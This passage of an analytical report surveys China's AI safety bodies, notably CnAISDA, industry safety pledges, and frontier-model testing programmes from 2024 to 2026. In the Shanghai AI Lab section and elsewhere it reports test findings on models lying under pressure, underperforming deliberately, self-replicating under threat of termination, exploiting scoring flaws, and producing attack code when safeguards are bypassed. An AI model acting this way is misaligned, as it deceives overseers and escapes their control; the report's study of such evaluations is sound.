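Singer and colleagues suggest that the English name puts "safety" first for foreigners, because safety was the reason for meeting them, and the Chinese name puts "development" first for Chinese officials, because development was the government's priority. They also guess that the founders may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had met without China. The founders did not use the English name consistently. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, wrote "Network" in a newspaper article about the launch, and the Tsinghua institute's own report switches between two word orders. The Chinese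 name, which calls it a network, is more accurate, because an association usually has officers and a membership procedure, and CnAISDA announced neither.

### Members and leading figures

CnAISDA has eight members. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts them into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and government-affiliated think tanks. The table uses the same groups, and most of its details about what each member contributes come from Singer and colleagues.

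| Member | Kind of body | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | CnAISDA's address and telephone number, and several of its best-known experts |
| Peking University | University | Academic standing; no distinct role announced |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Zeng Yi and his contacts at the United Nations |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-backed laboratory | Model tests, and a conference that attracts foreign researchers |
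| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory | Staff who build models and test them for severe risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Yao's researchers, some of whom study deception by AI agents |
| CAICT | Think tank under MIIT | Testing, standards work and links to companies |
| CCID | Think tank under MIIT | Support services for industry bodies |

Unlike the other members, CCID had done little international work on AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may have been included to provide the administrative support it gives other industry groups, or to speak for industrial development among members who mostly care about safety.

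DigiChina noted that neither Beijing-AISI nor Shanghai's AI Safety Governance Laboratory had become a member of CnAISDA. Beijing was still represented through Zeng, of the Institute of Automation, and Shanghai through the Shanghai AI Lab. Two of the eight members answered to MIIT, but CAC, the regulator most able to block a dangerous model, had no institution of its own in the network. CNCERT and TC260, on which CAC relies, were not members.

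CnAISDA had no director at its launch. Its website named ten experts without giving them roles, though a few clearly mattered more than the rest. Yao supplies scientific prestige, as the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and the recipient of a public letter of praise from Xi. He has also been unusually blunt about the danger of AI. He told the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2024 that people would be "eliminated" by a more powerful new species if they did nothing.

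Xue has experience turning such worries into policy. He advises the State Council, and in 2021 he chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology advisory body that published ethical norms requiring AI to stay under human control. He also runs a master's programme at Tsinghua in which about 80% of the students come from abroad.

Fu brings diplomatic experience and became CnAISDA's main public voice, though the website did not list her. In her article in the *South China Morning Post*, she urged the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that the models' transparency makes problems easier to find. Chinese companies lead the world in these models, so her safety argument matched the national commercial interest. Zeng is the most active of the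 four in international bodies. He served on the UN's advisory body on AI and has briefed the Security Council on the risk of extinction.

Tsinghua's prominence also has an institutional explanation. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as a main channel for policy ideas to reach the leadership, and Tsinghua has had close ties to foreign universities since its founding. An academic base suits an organisation that talks to foreigners about a sensitive subject because professors can explore ideas without committing a ministry, although this also means that ministries need not act on what the professors agree.

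### How the design works

The founders built the network from existing organisations. Each kept its own leadership, staff and research programme, and none handed over any work. The founders added only a common name, a website and a contact point at Tsinghua for foreign institutes.

The founders set up CnAISDA as a network rather than a government agency or a central laboratory. Members that test models still do so under their own names and to their own standards. CnAISDA runs no tests of its own and cannot require a company to hand over a model.

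The best-known explanation for this arrangement, from Singer and colleagues, is that it spared the government having to "pick winners" among competing institutions. Promoting Beijing's institute would have disappointed Shanghai, and choosing CAICT would have favoured MIIT over the other ministries. The network let every serious candidate share the status, and the leadership could still choose one later. It also let China join international talks without placing new requirements on its AI companies.

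The list of members supports this account, since the government gave neither city's dedicated institute the national title. But the list would have been the same if officials had failed to agree. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several side events in Paris, leaned towards the second explanation. The author described CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. The author took this as a sign that Chinese research institutions lacked a common leader on AI safety, and that the government had not made up its mind or preferred to leave things as they were. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that cannot decide between rivals has good reason to choose a network, which does not require it to pick one.

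Canada, France and India had also divided the work of a safety institute among existing organisations. China's use of a network therefore does not prove that it took the task lightly. The network was also no obvious barrier to joining the international group, since Canada and France both belonged to it.

CnAISDA differed from some of the other networks in the risks it addressed. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founding document included catastrophic and existential risk, which brought its concerns, though not its means, closer to those of the earliest institutes.

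### Government backing, money and staff

The organisers said at the launch that CnAISDA had the Chinese government's support, and Fu wrote the same, but no official publicly confirmed it at the time. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris for the summit as Xi's special representative, but the organisers' list of distinguished guests at the launch did not include him or any serving minister. Chinese state media covered the event extensively, which they would hardly have done if the leadership had disapproved.

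On 26 July 2025, at WAIC in Shanghai, Huo Fupeng said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Huo heads a centre for innovation-driven development at NDRC, the state economic planner. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the conference, described his statement as the first public confirmation by an official. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had named NDRC as a possible sponsor, and Huo's appearance fits their guess. NDRC does not regulate AI products, so its sponsorship would also help explain why CnAISDA has so little to do with regulation. But Huo's statement does not show that NDRC is in charge of CnAISDA, and no published document identifies which department is.

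In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had a separate budget, dedicated staff or a research team. The three looked again that autumn for *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, and still found no staff, budget or Chinese-language website. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's members may well pay for events and lend people informally, which would be enough for a conference but not for a testing programme.

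### The first year

CnAISDA's first big public event after the launch was the WAIC session at which Huo spoke. Earlier conferences had discussed AI safety in smaller forums, but this was the first plenary or main forum to make it an explicit theme. The programme included the Turing Award winners Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people might misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the warning notable because CAICT influences testing and standards. CAICT had already expressed alarm about AI in its 2024 report, but a public warning from its head about specific weapons went further.

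According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA also hosted well-attended panels with foreign experts on topics including technical verification and the risks from interactions among many AI agents, and many in the audience were probably hearing about these ideas for the first time. CnAISDA's events continued into a second year with a closed workshop at WAIC in July 2026, and its membership had not changed by then, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University.

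CnAISDA did not publish a model evaluation of its own in its first year. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI produced that summer's most substantial Chinese work on frontier risks, a risk management framework with tests of 18 models. The most concrete product under CnAISDA's name was a revised set of company safety commitments that CAICT had begun before CnAISDA existed.

### The company commitments

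On 24 December 2024, seven weeks before the Paris launch, 17 companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a voluntary pledge organised by the China AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. Its signatories included the young model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, and the established AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant and a ByteDance subsidiary also signed, as did the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

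They promised to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, build a safety team, and test models before release, including by red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave. They also promised to protect their data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limits and risks, and research frontier safety. The sixth commitment, on research, mentioned "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

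Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared this pledge with the one that mostly Western developers had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The promises were so similar, some in identical words, that he believed the Chinese drafters had worked from the Seoul text. The Chinese pledge was more detailed on data and infrastructure and added a line on open-source models. It lacked Seoul's central promise to define levels of risk that a company would not accept and to decide in advance what it would do if a model reached them. The Chinese companies promised only to set "realistic" risk baselines. Singer suggested that such limits may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

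He saw the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between American and Chinese developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standard for generative AI, whose risk list begins with violations of "core socialist values", so the project reads *anquan* in the pledge as mainly political security. The project also asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek recommended no programmes and praised the government's work on minority cultures, while Alibaba's named some programmes but added official messages.

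The chatbot answers show that companies follow the content rules, but they are weaker evidence about the pledge. Its text does not mention socialist values, and a company can censor its chatbot and also worry about losing control of an agent. China Media Project makes a stronger, narrower point that the pledge does not specify which severe risks a company must test for. A signatory could run only the content tests required for its CAC filing and claim to have carried out "security and safety testing".

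CAICT followed up on the pledge by asking signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share risk evaluation methods, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as models. The pledge has no penalties, but Singer notes that earlier pledges from the same alliance, in 2019 and 2020, preceded binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. That is a good reason to take the pledge seriously, although those rules dealt with harms that CAC already had the means to police.

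The second version, again led by CAICT, appeared at the WAIC plenary as CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. The sixth now included preventing the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", and a new seventh covered international cooperation and sharing good practices. Concordia AI said the revised sixth commitment put slightly more weight on frontier risks without defining them. But the drafters also removed the references to agents and robots, and the phrase about uncontrollable elements, which was the closest the original had come to mentioning loss of control. The new wording fits misuse by people better than it fits loss of control, the danger that most worries Yao and several of CnAISDA's other founders.

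Five companies joined: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is known mainly for frontier models. Moonshot AI, whose reasoning model Singer had put in the same class as DeepSeek's, was in neither group. StepFun was also in neither, though that same week one of its co-founders joined Yao, Xue and Hinton in signing a statement that called for red lines.

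The public record does not show whether DeepSeek refused to join the second round, from which AI Frontiers reported it was "conspicuously absent." The published framework names CnAISDA's members as its initiators and lists no companies. Concordia AI found the five newcomers on CAICT's website in addition to the original 17, which included DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have declined to endorse the new text, which would be important, or CAICT may never have asked the first signatories to sign again.

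Little is known about whether the companies keep their promises. CAICT's website summarised 43 practices that signatories use to carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them generic and of little use for judging individual companies. The Seoul pledge is somewhat easier to check because its signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhipu AI signed it in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the Paris summit. By autumn 2025, according to AI Frontiers, none of the three had fulfilled it, though Western companies' compliance was also patchy. CAICT said in July 2025 that it would use disclosure and testing to put the new framework into practice, and publishing test results for named companies would be the obvious way to do that.

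### Seed or diplomatic front

Analysts have suggested that CnAISDA may become a real Chinese safety institute, or that it may exist mainly to represent China at international meetings.

CnAISDA's members are one reason to see it as an early step towards a stronger institution. Several of them already test models, and an organisation that brings them together could in time agree on common methods or receive a budget. Singer and colleagues also argue that CnAISDA raised the standing of experts who are sincerely worried about catastrophe, and that these experts may be influencing the leadership. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

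The timing fits this argument, but the link between CnAISDA and the briefing is weak. The expert who briefed the Politburo that day was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and neither Singer and colleagues nor AI Frontiers lists him among CnAISDA's leading figures. The leadership had also promised an AI *anquan* supervision system in July 2024, before CnAISDA existed. The leadership's concern may have helped CnAISDA get approval, rather than CnAISDA causing the concern.

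The case that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front rests on what it has done so far. It introduced itself at a foreign summit, built its website in English and described its job as representing China. Its public work has consisted of meetings, mostly with foreign guests, and a pledge that CAICT was already running. Many observers had expected the supervision system promised in 2024 to include an institute that tested frontier models. AI Frontiers concluded that China had instead created something closer to "an engagement platform". Even that role might not last, since Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation with a much broader mandate, later named WAICO, at the same WAIC.

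The second reading better fits the evidence from CnAISDA's first year. CnAISDA did nothing that required the capacity of an institute, and nobody gave it that capacity. But "front" is too dismissive if it implies deception, because the founders openly described a body for dialogue. A known contact point is also useful when a foreign institute wants to compare test methods or report a dangerous finding. The first reading is a forecast, which a budget, permanent staff or a joint evaluation under CnAISDA's name would support.

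The launch settled one part of the earlier debate, which was whether China wanted a recognised counterpart to the foreign institutes. It did, and by July 2025 an official had said publicly that the government supported CnAISDA. No ministry had to give up authority for this, and nobody had to accept that Chinese models were dangerous enough to need independent testing. The launch left open whether the state needed its own testing institute or an agency that could stop a release. CnAISDA's members continued to test models separately, and developers had no new duty to submit models to any of them.

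## Who tests the models, 2024 to 2026

CnAISDA left testing to its members and anyone else who wanted to do it. By 2026, five Chinese organisations were testing advanced models for safety or preparing to. Two of these, CAICT and a centre for industrial information security, belong to MIIT. The Shanghai AI Lab and Beijing-AISI have government support of their own, and Concordia AI is non-governmental. Each chose its own tests and decided what counts as dangerous.

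None of the five can make a developer take part. CAC's filing procedure tests content, but there is no comparable procedure for dangerous capabilities. Zhang Linghan, whose team wrote one of the model AI laws, has explained that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. According to an interview cited in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the rules rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

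### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and works with the AI Industry Alliance to persuade companies to join. Jeff Ding, who publishes translations of Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks in the summer of 2025. He found that only CAICT's had regular updates.

The first version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications, as well as some topics closer to loss of control. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* mentions "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT was therefore interested in such risks from the start, although a test of a model's inclinations probably measures how the model describes itself more than what it can do.

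CAICT published narrower results in 2025. Its update of 8 May covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and all 15 models tested had hallucination rates above 10%. In July it released tests of 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. Ding overlooked the coding tests when he first wrote that the benchmark was shrinking, and later corrected himself, but he was right that the results had narrowed. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, also concluded that the results published in 2025 had narrowed to hallucination and the security of coding models.

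The coding tests came closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. CAICT asked the models to write programs from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words, and checked for faulty work and help with malware. AI Safety in China summarised the full results, which appeared that November. Non-experts who described what they wanted obtained functional attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, the models rejected fewer than 40% of requests. They resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

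These figures are good evidence that the safeguards were weak. They are less informative about the danger, because they do not show whether the code would work against a defended network or how much a criminal would gain compared with searching online.

Some of CAICT's other findings are harder to interpret. It reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 had a 200% increase in its rate of harmful output under attack, but did not name the model. Such an increase could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories. It called this a "new type of content security risk", so even its work on reasoning models was partly about content.

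A November 2025 CAICT report may explain why CAICT published so little on frontier risks. It ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence would be very severe, but CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and gave it "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about them at WAIC four months earlier. CAICT also acknowledged that foreign evaluations tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

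It is reasonable to decide what to regulate first by how likely each danger is, but this is a poor way to decide what to test, because testing is one of the main ways to find out how likely a danger is. An organisation that waits to test for a risk until it looks likely may discover it late. CAICT partly recognised this, since it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

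Less than three months later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The new version added three areas:

- frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
- the safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

By spring 2026 CAICT had tested only part of this list. Its first results of the year were for agents that run on a user's own device. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This matters because China's mandatory tests are about content, and the results suggest that a system can give acceptable answers and still carry out a harmful instruction. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 also covered only some of the new risks. AI Safety in China said it was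 unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

The 2026 tests are voluntary. Companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. The tests cover coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models, among others. In at least one, on using agents to automate security work, AI is a means of protection instead of a source of danger.

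CAICT has left the names of the models out of most of its published results. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to join, since a bad result does not embarrass them and a certificate gives them something to show customers. But it also prevents outsiders from telling which models are dangerous or whether a developer has fixed a problem. Most leading Chinese models are open-source, so in principle CAICT could download them, test them and publish the results by name without asking their developers.

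### The Shanghai AI Lab's thresholds and tests

The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the time of WAIC in July 2025. It sets out how developers should judge severe risks and what they should do about them. The lab then applied the framework to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

The framework analyses how the environment a model runs in, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible could combine to cause harm. For example, a criminal gang could use an agent that has access to a company's network and is skilled at finding software flaws. The analysis leads to two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to it.

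The two lines divide models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can deploy a model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough. This goes further than the Chinese company commitments, in which the companies promised only "realistic" risk baselines. But the lab cannot order a company to suspend anything, so a red rating would only be advice.

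Of the 18 models, eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek and ten from foreign developers. None crossed a red line. The table gives the results for each of the seven risk areas and the lab's additions in its February 2026 update.

| Risk area | What the lab tested | Result in July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Security puzzles and autonomous attacks | All models green | More complex and realistic attack tasks |
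| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusal of requests | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most models yellow | Ten newer models; training to resist persuasion |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberate underperformance in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of bad training data on honesty |
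| Uncontrolled AI research | Secret pursuit of a different goal during development | All models green | Agents that expand their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying a working version onto other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of termination |
| Collusion | Fraud by several agents working together | No zone given | No update |

The lab could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, but it did not find that they had. Its tests could show that a model knew dangerous facts or could correct a protocol, but the lab said that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. It assigned no zone for collusion because that danger depends on how many systems interact as well as on what one model can do. It also found that safety scores for newer models were gradually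 declining in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, although none had crossed a red line.

AI Frontiers credited the lab with building on the best international practice. The lab took some of its tools from abroad, including Inspect, the evaluation software that Britain's AI Security Institute developed, and CyBench, a set of security puzzles. Foreign institutes can therefore check its results more easily than those from a purely Chinese test.

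The update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers five of the seven areas. It includes 13 models that were available by the end of January 2026. Eight came from six Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu AI. The other five came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. DeepSeek, which had two models in the first round, had none in the second.

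The cyber tests use PACEbench, which the lab developed with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In many earlier tests every target had a flaw, so an agent could assume that there was something to find. PACEbench also includes machines without flaws, which is closer to a real network. Its 32 isolated environments come in four kinds:

- 17 with one machine and one known flaw
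- seven with several machines, most of them mixing vulnerable and safe ones
- five in which the agent must take over one machine to reach the next
- three in which a web application firewall, a filter that blocks malicious requests, protects the target.

An agent passes if it retrieves a hidden piece of text, called a flag, in at least one of five attempts. It may take up to 80 steps in the simplest environments and 150 in the others. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is a weighted sum of the results, with single flaws and protected targets counting for 20% each, and mixed networks and chains for 30% each.

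Of the ten models with published scores, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 0.335, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best Chinese model at 0.190, and xAI's Grok-4 came last at 0.012. Claude scored 0.59 on single flaws but only 0.37 on mixed networks and 0.133 on chains. No agent reached the final target in the hardest chain, which had three flaws spread over two connected networks. Claude and Google's Gemini-3-Pro took over the first machine but could not reach the next.

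Liu and colleagues also write that no model got past a firewall, but their scores contradict this. They give Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 each on the protected targets, which would mean that each got past one of the three firewalls. These models' overall scores add up only if that success is included. The claim that no model succeeded may be left over from the original PACEbench study, in which none of seven earlier models bypassed the defences. The discrepancy matters because one of the main reasons for regarding these models as limited attackers is that they cannot defeat current defences. All the models predate February 2026, so their failures are not a reliable guide to what newer systems can do.

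The update has more worrying findings on deception. When the lab trained models on data containing bad examples, a share of 1% to 5% was enough to make them dishonest in unrelated areas. A developer could therefore create a deceptive model by accident, through poor control of its training data. The lab also found that agents that build up their own memories and tools continued to exploit flaws in how their work was scored and to reuse unsafe tools. Reminding them to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not appear to make agents less safe.

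The lab also tested remedies, which CAICT and most other testers leave to developers. In one experiment, an attacking agent looked for a software flaw and reported it, and a defending agent used the report to fix it. The fix counted as a success only if the attack no longer worked and the service still did, since shutting the service down would also stop the attack. In another experiment, training models to resist manipulation reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62%.

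The Shanghai AI Lab's main advantages over CAICT are that it publishes its methods in detail and names the models it tests. It can do so because it chooses models that are already available and doesn't need their developers' agreement. This also means its tests come too late to inform a decision about the first release. Neither round included any of the lab's own models. It may have had practical reasons, but a state laboratory that rates its competitors would be more convincing if it published the same tests of its own models.

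### Beijing-AISI's benchmark

Beijing-AISI published its own test suite in February 2026, the same month as CAICT's new benchmark and the Shanghai AI Lab's update. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present it in *ForesightSafety Bench* as a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risks. The suite put Beijing-AISI in direct competition with the other two, which already had test suites for such risks.

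Twenty of the 21 authors list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, but 18 also belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and Zeng Yi is the last author. Beijing-AISI can therefore draw on an established research group, and its output is partly the Academy's.

Beijing-AISI has also released a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. Such a tool checks one piece of software as people use it, while a benchmark compares models under controlled conditions.

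Zeng's institute has also said more than most testers about when models should be tested. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published that November. Beijing-AISI staff helped write it. CAC organises the conference, and experts from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed, although the document does not represent the official position of any of them. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, the document recommends dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming before deployment, with thresholds agreed in advance and the means to shut a system down.

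The study also examined public information on how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier risks. Most were relatively strong on institutions and organisation, but weaker on technical evaluation and checking compliance. The study expressly avoids ranking countries, so it does not show where China stands. Still, the pattern resembles China's position in 2026, when new bodies were more common than tests that developers had to pass.

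### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track changes over time, which one-off evaluations cannot do. The platform gives models a Risk Index in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report covered models from 15 developers.

*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the highest Risk Index on record rose over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These increases are weak evidence that models in general became riskier, because the measure is the worst score any model has had so far. It can never fall, and one high-risk release can raise it even if every other model has become safer.

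OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low scores in all four areas, while scores for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models peaked early and then declined. GPT and Claude were among the most capable models in the world at the time, so the index cannot be measuring capability alone. A capable model with strong safeguards can score lower than a less capable one without them. The index is therefore useful for judging a model as its developer offers it, but less useful for an open-source model, because users may be able to remove the safeguards.

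In May 2026 AI Safety in China announced Concordia AI's findings for the first quarter, which were that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety with respect to loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17% to 50% in its first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase should be read with caution, because the new version had launched only weeks earlier and any change to the tests or scoring would affect the comparison. Still, an early-warning system exists to detect models crossing such thresholds, and no Chinese authority was obliged to respond when they did.

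Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, but it works closely with others in the field. It wrote the 2025 framework with the Shanghai AI Lab, so if the two reach similar conclusions about a model, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from unconnected organizations. In November 2026 it also published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, the developer formerly called Zhipu AI. Five of the contributors came from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. Such cooperation can bring safety ideas into a company much faster than outside criticism can, but it complicates Concordia AI's position when it rates that company's models.

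### A second benchmark under MIIT

In July 2026 MIIT began work on another safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, is building it. The centre asked companies and experts to help, arguing that current frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to support compliance.

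CAICT is also under MIIT and had published its own expanded benchmark five months earlier. The centre's complaint about current frameworks could apply to CAICT's work, but Chen's account of the notice does not mention CAICT. MIIT's reasons for wanting two benchmarks are unclear. It may want the centre to test compliance and CAICT to do broader research, or the two bodies may be competing for the same role.

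The new benchmark's content supports the first explanation. It tests content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 specific risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI. The centre is probably turning TC260's list into a standard test, although matching numbers do not prove it. If so, the benchmark will help companies meet the existing content rules but will have little to do with weapons or loss of control.

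The centre plans to combine automated tests with human oversight. One technique, fuzzing, feeds a system many unusual or malformed inputs to see what makes it fail. The centre aims to control hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. Companies can volunteer to help build the benchmark, but the announcement does not appear to oblige anyone to take the finished test.

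### Overlaps and gaps

In July 2025 CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab both published results on the cyber risks of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. CAICT concluded that most of the coding models it tested were at medium or high risk, while the lab placed every model it tested in the green zone for cyber offence. CAICT mainly tested whether a model would help a novice write attack code, and the lab tested whether it could carry out an attack, so the results did not necessarily conflict. But an official who read only one report would have formed a very different impression depending on which one it was, and China had no body responsible for reconciling the two.

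The table shows how the four testing programmes that are easiest to compare cover the main risks. "Listed" means that a benchmark names the risk but had no published results on it by spring 2026.

| Risk | CAICT | Shanghai AI Lab | Concordia AI | MIIT's industrial security centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Results for coding models, 2025 | Results, 2025 and 2026 | Risk Index | Not among its six dimensions |
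| Biological and chemical | Listed under misuse in dangerous domains | Results, 2025 only | Risk Index for each | Not among its six dimensions |
| Deception | Listed | Results, 2025 and 2026 | No separate index | Not among its six dimensions |
| Loss of control | Listed | Results on self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, 2025 and 2026 | Risk Index | Not among its six dimensions |
| Agents | Results for on-device agents, 2026 | Results on memory, tools and Moltbook, 2026 | No separate index | Not among its six dimensions |

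The programmes duplicate each other's work most on cyber risk. Some of this duplication is valuable because different methods can expose weaknesses that a single test would miss. Beijing-AISI's work on frontier risks adds another check. It would help if the programmes also ran a few identical tests on the same models, which would show whether differences in their results came from the models or the methods.

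Most of the gaps are on the ministry's side. CAICT has the closest links to companies and to MIIT, but by spring 2026 it had published no results under its new headings of deception, loss of control or dangerous misuse. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI had published results in these areas, but they have less direct access to the officials who might act on them. Testing for biological and chemical risks is particularly weak because the Shanghai AI Lab had not updated its tests since July 2025, when it could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone.

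Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center that would bring together industry, safety experts and regulators and unify testing methods and standards. They argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models and track how they spread. According to AI Safety in China, they think these models do not yet urgently need regulation, but that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. Their proposal implies that the existing testers are not enough, so even in testing, where China is most active, some experts are still debating what it needs to build as well as who should do the work.

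## Who writes the standards and handles emergencies, 2024 to 2026

A common standard for what to test for and what results are acceptable would settle some of the differences between these testers. Writing it would fall to TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which has published a framework on AI *anquan* every September since 2024 and set up a dedicated working group on AI safety in March 2026. At about the same time, Chinese agencies had to deal with a real security problem involving an AI agent called OpenClaw. Their response is good evidence of who does what when something goes wrong.

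### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 released the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, the second on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026, each during National Cybersecurity Week, a yearly public campaign. The first version was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments, companies, researchers and others. Its English text is in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that keeps a standards expert in China.

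CAC guided the drafting of each version of the framework, but the organisers varied. CNCERT brought the drafters together for the second version, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 did this itself for the third, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which names two contributors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre.

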